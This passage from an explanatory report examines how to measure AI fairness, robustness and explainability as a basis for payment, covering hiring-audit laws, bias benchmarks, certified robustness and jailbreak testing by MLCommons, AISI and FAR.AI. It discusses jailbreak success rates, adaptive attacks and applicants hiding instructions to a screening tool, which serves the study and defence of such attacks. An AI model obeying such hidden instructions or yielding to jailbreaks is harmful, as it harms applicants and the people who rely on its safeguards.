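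Call those two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. In group A this gives 1 − *x* = *y*, and in group B it gives 1 − *x* = 4*y*. Both equations can hold only if *y* = 0 and *x* = 1, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions are compatible only when the groups have equal base rates. The conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to scores that a human panel assigns.

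Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the vendor, answered correctly that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

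The base rates may be wrong. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. In hiring, "qualified" may mean that past managers gave similar people good reviews. If those managers underrated group B, the group has more than 20 qualified members, and a tool could satisfy equalised odds when measured against the reviews while repeating the managers' mistake.

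### Choosing before paying

The vendor in the example would earn a bonus for equalised odds, but not one for predictive parity or the four-fifths rule. If the contract requires only that the system be "fair", the vendor can report whichever number looks best. The payer therefore has to choose a measure beforehand, based on whom it wants to protect. Equalised odds suits a payer most worried about qualified people being turned away more often in one group. Predictive parity matters more if managers will rely on each approval. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where a law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

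The choice of measure also depends on how easily an auditor can get the data. To calculate the selection-rate ratio, an auditor needs only the number of people who applied and the number approved in each group. Equalised odds requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, which is hard because the employer never sees them at work. The ratio's simpler data requirements make it attractive to regulators, although it does not take qualifications into account.

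A vendor can exploit that. The tool in the example needs 12 more approvals in group B, for a total of 36, to reach a ratio of 0.8. The vendor could pick those 12 at random from the 76 members the tool rejected. Only four of the 76 are qualified, so the 12 would include, on average, 0.6 qualified people and 11.4 unqualified ones. The tool would then meet the four-fifths rule, but its precision in group B would drop from 67% to about 46%, and it would approve about 24% of the group's unqualified applicants instead of 10%. It would also violate individual fairness, since a rejected member of group B would get a 16% chance of approval and an otherwise identical member of group A would get none. The vendor could even pass by rejecting 15 of group A's approved applicants at random, which would help nobody in group B.

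A perfect tool would fail, because it would approve all 50 qualified members of group A and all 20 of group B, for a ratio of 0.40, lower than the flawed tool's 0.53. To raise the ratio without approving unqualified people or rejecting qualified ones, the employer would have to attract more qualified applicants from group B, and the vendor has little control over that. So the ratio is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a trigger for payment.

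### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish such a ratio if they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Under Local Law 144, these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one, and does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8.

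The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity. Other discrimination law still applies, so a low published ratio could become evidence in a lawsuit.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but men hold all of the top 20 places. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top 20 will see no women. The four researchers worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits,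 so they had little commercial reason to criticize them.

Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

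Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which is less than a discrimination case can cost. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Of the 386 impact ratios that employers published, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Selective publication seems a likelier explanation than fair tools, because the auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the rule.

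Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The contrast with nine in 386 is smaller than it looks, because each audit reports many ratios and is counted in the 53% if even one is low.

Even these ratios may be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers therefore calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced and *m* applicants have no recorded group, the rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *m*) and (*s* + *m*)/(*n* + *m*). In the example where 40 of 100 women were selected, if there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 advanced. Compared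 with the men's 50%, the impact ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2.

Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the share falls to 28%, which is still too high for a bonus that starts at 0.8.

Some of the audits contained almost no information about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make almost any tool look fair. Employers may also post an audit that pools data from several users of the same software, so a company's published ratio may include few or none of its own decisions.

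The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's audit of the first two years of enforcement, published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also tested the city's complaints line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

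Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. The department promised better reviews and more use of the city's technical experts, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources. That is a serious gap, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them can't complain about it.

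Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, describes a department with a new commissioner, more staff, a unit for data-heavy investigations, and priorities that include algorithmic decision-making.

Federal support for the ratio is weakening. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidance on practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. This is probably the guidance that contains the four-fifths rule. The Trump administration also wants to stop requiring large employers to file yearly reports on the make-up of their workforce (ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026)). Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from those reports. A scheme that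 borrows its threshold and categories from another government may have to write its own if that government drops them.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Unlike New York's employers, Meta had to meet a numerical target. In June 2022 the US government sued the company over housing advertisements on Facebook. An advertiser chose an eligible audience, and Meta's algorithms then picked which of those people saw the advertisement, based partly on characteristics such as sex and race. The government alleged that this skewed who saw the advertisements and broke the Fair Housing Act.

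Under the settlement, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and built a "Variance Reduction System" to make the audience that sees an advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 65% of the people who see an advertisement, the gap on a simple measure is 15 percentage points. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (January 2023), by the end of 2023 Meta had to keep the variance for most housing advertisements to 10% or less in 91.7% of cases for sex and 81.0% for estimated race or ethnicity.

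This is a form of equal selection rates, and it suits housing advertisements better than hiring. Nobody has to be qualified to see an advertisement for a flat, so the metric doesn't need to account for qualifications. But it takes the eligible audience as given, so an advertiser who starts with a skewed audience could get a perfect score. The settlement deals with this separately by barring targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics. The target also sets no limit on the variance by sex for 8.3% of the covered advertisements, or on the variance by race for 19%. The race figures are estimates, so errors in them can hide a real gap or create a false one.

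The enforcement was much stronger than New York's. Meta had to report regularly to an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, and a court could settle disputes about what data Meta had to hand over. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, a summary of the case last updated in January 2025, lists five verification reports dated between June 2023 and October 2024 but does not state whether Meta met the targets. The agreed period of court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026 unless the court extended it.

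Meta's reward for hitting the target was avoiding further legal trouble, which was an incentive only because the government had already sued. A voluntary bonus would lack that threat, but it could still be built on the same single metric, deadline, named reviewer and access to the data.

### Testing language models for bias

An auditor can count the approvals a hiring tool produces, but a general-purpose language model may be used for tasks as different as writing stories and screening job applicants. Developers therefore often test the model itself with standard questions. Parrish and colleagues introduced one of the best-known sets, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), in 2022. Its questions come in two versions. An invented item in the same style might begin: "A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old collected new laptops at work. Who had trouble setting one up?" The model can choose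 either person or answer that there isn't enough information.

In this ambiguous version, the only correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the 75-year-old is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds that the 25-year-old forgot a password and asked for help, while the 75-year-old finished in five minutes, so the correct answer is now the 25-year-old. This version tests whether a stereotype overrides clear evidence. It also identifies models that avoid mistakes by always answering that they can't tell.

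To score the answers, the tester sets aside every "can't tell" and finds the share of the rest that match the stereotype. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a number from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). For ambiguous items, the tester multiplies this number by the share of items the model got wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers "can't tell" on 80 of 100 ambiguous items, and 15 of the other 20 answers match the stereotype. Its score is (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.1. A score near zero can mean that the model rarely guesses, or that it guesses often but about equally in both directions. Disambiguated items also test reading comprehension, so a more capable model may do better on them without being fairer.

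Unlike BBQ, a paired-decision test asks the model to make decisions about people. The tester gives the model the same job application twice, changing only a detail that suggests race or sex, such as the name, and asks whether to interview the applicant. If the model recommends an interview for 300 of 1,000 applications under one set of names and 270 under another, the gap is three percentage points and the selection-rate ratio is 0.9. Because everything else is identical, the names must have caused any gap too large to be explained by chance. Tamkin and colleagues used this design in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), asking a model for yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans while varying the person's age, gender and race.

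The gap can miss some unfairness. If 40 applicants gain an interview when the name is changed and another 40 lose one, the gap is zero, even though the name may have affected 80 decisions. Counting these reversals comes closer to measuring individual fairness. But models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester also has to run each application several times with the same name to see how many reversals happen anyway.

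A paired test also can't replace the group measures. The tool in the worked example could treat every pair of identical applications the same and still have a selection-rate ratio of 0.53, because the two groups submitted different applications.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum et al., 2025) suggests that simple bias tests are a poor guide to how models behave in use. The study ran standard tests of whether a model links occupations to a gender in a single predicted word, then compared the results with those from longer texts of the kind people request, such as bedtime stories and language exercises. The two sets of results had no significant correlation, and the standard tests did no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in the longer texts. The study covered only gender and occupation, so it doesn't show that BBQ fails in the same way, but a payer can't assume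 that BBQ does better.

Paired tests come closer to real decisions, but small changes to the set-up can reverse their results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks studied models that screened job applicants. In a simple test, a sentence telling the models not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, gaps by race and sex appeared even with that sentence in the prompt. The models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, which a test that looked only for bias against black applicants and women could miss. Removing names didn't solve the problem, because the models also reacted to clues such as an applicant's college.

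A vendor could therefore pass a paired test honestly and still sell a tool that discriminates once an employer adds its own instructions. Anyone paying for fairness in hiring would need to run the test with the employer's actual prompt, job description and cut-off, and repeat it whenever one of them changes.

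## Measuring robustness

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or working conditions change. The hiring models that began to discriminate once researchers added realistic instructions were not robust to that change. A system can withstand one kind of change and fail under another, so an auditor cannot check a vendor's general promise of "a robust system". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from a specific claim, such as the minimum accuracy an image classifier will keep when a tester adds a stated amount of noise.

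### Disturbance, new settings and attack

The mildest kind of change is ordinary disturbance, such as noise, blur, bad lighting or a broken part. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a system that uses two motion sensors to recognise what its wearer is doing. If one sensor switches off to save power, accuracy can fall drastically. Testers usually measure the accuracy drop, which is the accuracy on clean inputs minus the accuracy on corrupted versions of the same inputs.

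The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted inputs can mislead on its own. A model that goes from 95% to 89% loses six points and a model that goes from 70% to 68% loses two, yet the first is more accurate on both. A payer would do better to reward accuracy on corrupted inputs.

Robustness can also mean that a system still works for a new population or in a new setting. A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool developed at another hospital with younger patients and a different make of scanner. The tool's inputs would be undamaged but would differ from its training data. The indicator is accuracy on data from the new setting, or accuracy for the group where it is lowest. If a tool is right for 95% of 900 patients at one hospital and 70% of 100 patients at another, its overall accuracy is 92.5% and its worst-group accuracy is 70%.

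Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be lower than the true figure, because bad luck in any one group is enough to lower it. Suppose a tool is exactly 90% accurate for each of ten groups, and a tester samples 100 people from each. The worst group will typically score about 85%. A firm that reports on more groups will look worse even if its product is no different, so the payer has to set the groups and sample sizes beforehand.

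Under deliberate attack, somebody searches for inputs that make the system fail. Against an image classifier, the attacker might alter a few pixels. Against a language model, the attacker writes a prompt that gets past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The indicator is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the developer meant to prevent. Fog doesn't look for weak points, but an attacker does, and can use the same one again and again. A good average under random disturbance is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack. (All these indicators concern a system's answers; whether its explanations stay stable is a question about explainability.)

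### Certified robustness

An attack can fail because the system is robust or because the attack is weak. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. They instead offer a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a classifier's answer.

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Small malicious changes to the image have little effect on how often each answer appears because the noise is much larger.

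Let *p*_A be the probability that the original model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. An attacker can't change the smoothed classifier's answer by moving the image a distance of less than

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 90%, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

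In their proof, Cohen and colleagues consider all models that give answer A on 90% of noisy copies and find the worst case, the model whose vote for A shrinks fastest as the attacker moves the image. When the image has moved a distance *d*, A's share of that model's vote is Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.5). The share is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64, where another answer could win. Any other model with the same starting probabilities keeps A as its majority answer up to at least that distance.

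The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker could change 100 values by about 16 steps each on the usual 255-step scale. But brightening all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by a single step, which nobody would notice, gives a distance of about 1.5. The guarantee doesn't cover that, nor does it cover a rotated image, fog or a new hospital's patients unless the change is small by this measure. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have since certified regions of other shapes, but they have also found a series of negative results about smoothing.

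The radius measures only how stable a classifier's answer is, so a classifier that consistently mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue can have a large one. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and certifies at a given radius, is a better indicator for a payer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues achieved certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The classifiers used for these three radii were right on 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered images.

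A vendor must also ship the smoothed classifier, including its voting step, because the proof doesn't apply to the original model. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and left up to a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong.

These methods could support a payment for a narrow claim, such as a camera system's resistance to slight tampering with its images. They are much harder to apply to a chatbot because text has no comparable measure of the distance between two inputs. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Testers of language models therefore mostly have to attack the models and count how many attacks succeed.

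### The attacker's budget

If each attempt to jailbreak a model has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Software can make many attempts with little effort, so readers can learn little from a 1% attack success rate without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

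Real attempts aren't independent. An average success rate of 1% could describe a model that complies with any harmful request one time in a hundred, or a model that always complies with 1% of requests and never with the others. An attacker with 100 tries at a randomly chosen request succeeds 63% of the time against the first model and 1% of the time against the second. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. So a tester has to measure success over the relevant number of attempts and can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

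OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, measures robustness against attackers who adjust their approach over several turns of conversation. The model passes a test of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. For indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, the card uses a simpler average. The defence's success rate on that test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would still succeed at least once 19% of the time, down from 98%.

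### Proving that failures are rare

A system that has no failures in 300 attacks may still have a failure rate of about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the probability of no failures in 300 attacks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result can't rule out that rate at the usual 95% confidence. In general, the highest rate compatible with no failures in *n* trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Cohen and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound *p*_A when every noisy copy gets the same answer.

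Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If an agent passed all of the 5,000-plus simulations behind the AIUC-1 insurance certificate, that would support a claim that its failure rate is below 0.06%, but only if the simulations were a random sample of the situations it will meet in use. Nobody can sample attacks that don't exist yet.

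In large tests, another AI model often judges whether each reply was harmful. If this judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% will appear to fail about 1.1% of the time. More trials won't correct this error, but a payer can reduce it by having people recheck a sample of the judge's verdicts, especially the replies it flagged as harmful.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

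The cheapest test uses the same list of attacks on every system. MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, takes this approach in its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark grades how safely a system responds to ordinary harmful prompts, then applies widely known jailbreaks and measures the loss of performance, which MLCommons calls the "Resilience Gap". None of the 39 models tested kept its safety rating under attack. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers text prompts, no system earned the top grade, "Excellent", and three earned "Very Good" (somewhat better than a reference system). MLCommons removed the systems' names from these results, so buyers can't reward those three.

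The gap has the same weakness as the accuracy drop, since an unsafe system has little safety to lose and so its gap can be small. Sample size is less of a worry because MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 prompts across the whole AILuminate family. But when the attacks are public, developers can tune their systems to resist those particular attacks.

A fixed list of prompts can also favour one firm over another. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. For the fixed tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI warns that those earlier models should therefore be expected to score low. Similarly, if a payer builds its list from prompts that broke firm A's product, firm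 A will tend to score worse than an equally weak competitor. OpenAI also partly guards against overfitting by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it did not use to produce training data.

Tests of robustness are harder when attackers adapt to the defence. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack against two of Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. They almost completely withstood fixed methods of disguising a request, and most failures came from attacks that changed after each reply. A payer who tested only with fixed disguises would have missed most of the weakness.

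### Hours and dollars

A tester can measure the effort needed to break a safeguard instead of counting successful attacks. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says they found one in every system they had tested. For questions about biological misuse, one system took ten minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

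Protection also varies by type of misuse within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the effort needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A payer who bought a single figure for "safeguard strength" could get the result for the best-protected category and know nothing about the others.

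AISI's findings ease the worry that a safety bonus would mostly reward capability. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them, and a reward could plausibly increase that effort.

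Hours are still an awkward basis for a contract. Each figure may rest on one team's search, and a luckier or more skilled team could have taken half as long. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness. The seven-hour attack required a new method, but if someone publishes that method, the next attacker may need only minutes. The time also depends on how much access testers have. OpenAI gave AISI's testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. This access helps find and fix weaknesses, but it should also shorten the search. A reward based on hours would then penalise the firms that gave testers the most access, unless every firm had to give the same access.

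FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures robustness in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The toolkit automatically recombines known techniques, and FAR.AI ran it against four models under identical conditions. Breaking Grok 4.5 across every domain tested cost $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

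These results don't contradict AISI's record of breaking every system it tests, because AISI's experts can invent new attacks and the toolkit mostly can't. They also don't contradict the red-team study's finding that Fable 5 still has weaknesses. A model that complies with 70% of harmful requests under a cheap attack would have no universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition, but the attack would have many successes by the study's.

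| Method | Example | Reported result | Main weakness as a basis for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | MLCommons | None of 39 models kept its safety rating | Developers can prepare for known attacks |
| Adaptive automated attacks | *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* | Most remaining failures came from adaptive attacks | Result depends on the attacker's software and budget |
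| Expert time | AISI | From ten minutes to more than seven hours | Few trials, and unequal skill and access |
| Cost to break | FAR.AI | From $58 to more than $14,000 | Price applies to one toolkit |

Of these, the dollar figure is the easiest for an official to use, because it has a unit and FAR.AI treated every model alike. FAR.AI suggests that governments could write its accompanying minimum standard, a list of known attacks a model should withstand, into purchasing requirements. It also warns that passing doesn't certify a model as secure, and that for some models an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the low-effort attacker on which the dollar figures are based.

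The budgets are small compared with what a developer can spend. OpenAI devoted more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost more than 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000. Outside testers who can't afford such searches need to see the developer's results.

### Requirements for a robustness audit

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But it doesn't specify how auditors should judge whether a system's level is appropriate. To fill that gap, Owotogbe and colleagues published 44 requirements for robustness audits in October 2026. They drew 43 from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them.

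Under these requirements, an audit would define the claim, the system's boundary, the disturbances covered and any exclusions. The auditor would be independent and have enough access to support the conclusion. Some conclusions might require only querying the system, while others might require inspecting the model's internals, or also reading the developer's code, documents and test results. The audit would use several kinds of stress test where one isn't enough, and record how greater robustness affects accuracy, fairness, privacy and cost. A change in the model, its users or the known attacks would trigger a new assessment.

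The 44th requirement, which came from two respondents' comments, is that an auditor should identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. This matters for a product like the travel agency's chatbot, because the supplier may replace the underlying model a month after the agency passes an audit.

The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed with 81% of the items they rated, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the researchers' threshold for strong support. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers invited 1,720 people they found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and the 143 who replied were probably those who cared most about the subject. The respondents also didn't have to choose between requirements or pay for them, so their approval does little to show which ones a small firm could skip.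 Nobody has yet tested whether the list improves real audits, and it leaves pass marks to whoever commissions the audit.

### Writing a payable indicator

An obvious threat to the public employer's shortlisting tool is an applicant who hides instructions to the tool in an application. The contract would have to name that threat and the attacker's powers, for instance that the applicant controls the text and sees the result but can't inspect the model. It would then limit the number of attempts, for example to 20 versions of each application, and let the attacker adapt after each result. As in a fairness test, the auditor would draw the applications from the employer's own vacancies, and would use attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

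The result also needs a confidence interval, and the reward should depend on the upper limit for the attack success rate. Suppose one vendor had no successful attacks in 300 campaigns (each a full set of 20 versions) and another had five in 3,000. The first has the lower observed rate, but its true rate could be as high as 1%, while the second's is unlikely to exceed 0.35%. Basing the reward on the upper limit favours the second vendor and gives both a reason to test more, whereas using the observed rate would reward the first for stopping early.

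Finally, the contract has to limit how much the defence harms honest users. OpenAI's system card reports refusals of harmless requests alongside unsafe answers, because a model can always lower one rate by raising the other. The employer's tool could resist nearly every hidden instruction by rejecting any application with unusual formatting. If ten of 100,000 applications contained hidden instructions and the tool wrongly rejected 1% of the rest, it would turn away about 1,000 honest applicants to stop at most ten dishonest ones.

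## Measuring explainability

Suppose the employer's tool rejects an honest applicant for unusual formatting, but its explanation gives too little experience as the main reason. The explanation is short and clear, and a recruiter may find it convincing, but it is false. The tool would still reject the same layout if the applicant had five more years of experience. If a payer measured explainability by asking recruiters whether they liked the explanations, this one would score well.

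### Four properties of an explanation

Explanations like this often come from software that examines the model from outside. The two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, give each input feature, such as experience or a test result, a number showing its importance to one decision. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

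SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose the tool would score an applicant 0.2 given no information about them, 0.5 given only their experience, 0.4 given only their test result, and 0.9 given both. Experience raises the score by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The test result's value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

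*Fidelity* means that the explanation accurately reflects how the model works. An auditor can check it with a deletion test, which replaces the values of the explanation's top-ranked features with averages and runs the model again. If replacing the top three lowers an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.3, while replacing three random features lowers it only to 0.8, the explanation has correctly identified features that affect the score. But deletion can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 14 years of experience, and the model's output for them may reveal little about how it scores real ones. The test can also miss features that are duplicated. If an application states the applicant's degree in two places, deleting one copy may change nothing even though the degree determined the outcome.

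*Stability* means that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. The auditor adds a little noise to an application and counts, for example, how many of the top five features stay in the top five. More stability isn't always better. If the tool rejects everyone who scores below 60 on a test, applicants who score 59 and 61 should get different explanations.

*Brevity* is the easiest property to measure. The auditor counts the features needed to cover, say, 80% of the total importance. However, a vendor can shorten any explanation by leaving features out. If a model relied equally on 83 features, an explanation that listed three of them would cover less than 4% of the total.

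Measuring *usefulness* requires a test with people. In a human prediction task, one group sees applications with the tool's decisions, and another group sees the same material with explanations. Both groups then predict the tool's decisions on new applications. If the first group is right 60% of the time and the second 72%, the estimated gain from the explanations is 12 percentage points. With 100 independent answers per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the gain could be due to chance. With 500 per group, it runs from about 6 to 18. Needing so many answers from people makes usefulness much more expensive to measure than the other three.

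A recruiter might learn to predict every rejection the tool makes and still accept the mistaken ones, so a payer who cares about decisions should also measure how often explanations help recruiters catch the tool's errors. Some users also need to know how to change the result. Mamun and colleagues give the example of a system that detects abnormal blood glucose. A patient told only that the level is abnormal may not know how to prevent it next time. A counterfactual explanation gives the patient something to act on by showing what change in the inputs would have led to a normal result.

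### A trust score for explanations

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combined two of these properties into one number. Their August paper defines a trust score

*T* = α*R* + β*F*, with α + β = 1,

where *R* is stability (which they call robustness) and *F* is fidelity. By default both weights are 0.5.

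To find *R*, the auditor rescales the importance numbers so that they sum to 1, adds random noise to the input, and computes a new explanation. *R* is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new explanations. With base-2 logarithms, this divergence ranges from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for explanations that have no factors in common. *R* can stay high even when an explanation changes in a way that a reader would notice. Suppose an explanation gives experience 60% of the importance, the test result 30% and education 10%. If noise swaps the first two percentages, the applicant gets a different main reason, but *R* is still about 0.93.

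For fidelity, the auditor replaces the top *k* features with their averages. If *f*(*x*) is the model's original output and *f*(*x*₋ₖ) the output after deletion, the paper's formula is

*F*ₖ = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ₖ)| / (|*f*(*x*)| + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *F* is the average over several values of *k*.

The researchers tried this on models that predict chronic malnutrition in Madagascar. They had 253 records from 23 regions, and each record had 83 features, such as rainfall, rice production and market prices. They trained a random forest, XGBoost (another method that combines decision trees) and a neural network on 208 records, and explained each model with SHAP and LIME. For the audit, they used 30 of the other 45 records, with ten noisy copies of each, and deleted the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features. All three models had an AUC above 0.99, which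 is near-perfect on this standard measure, although the mildest of the four malnutrition classes had only three records.

The formula for *F* has a serious problem. The researchers take an *F* near 1 to mean that deleting the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when deletion changes nothing. Their results fit the formula rather than their description, because *F* generally falls as they delete more features. For the neural network, deleting LIME's top three features changed the output by only 1.6% on average, yet the researchers take the resulting *F*₃ of 0.984 as evidence that those features matter.

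The table shows how much difference this makes. Its last column replaces *F* with 1 − *F*, so that explanations score higher when they identify features that matter.

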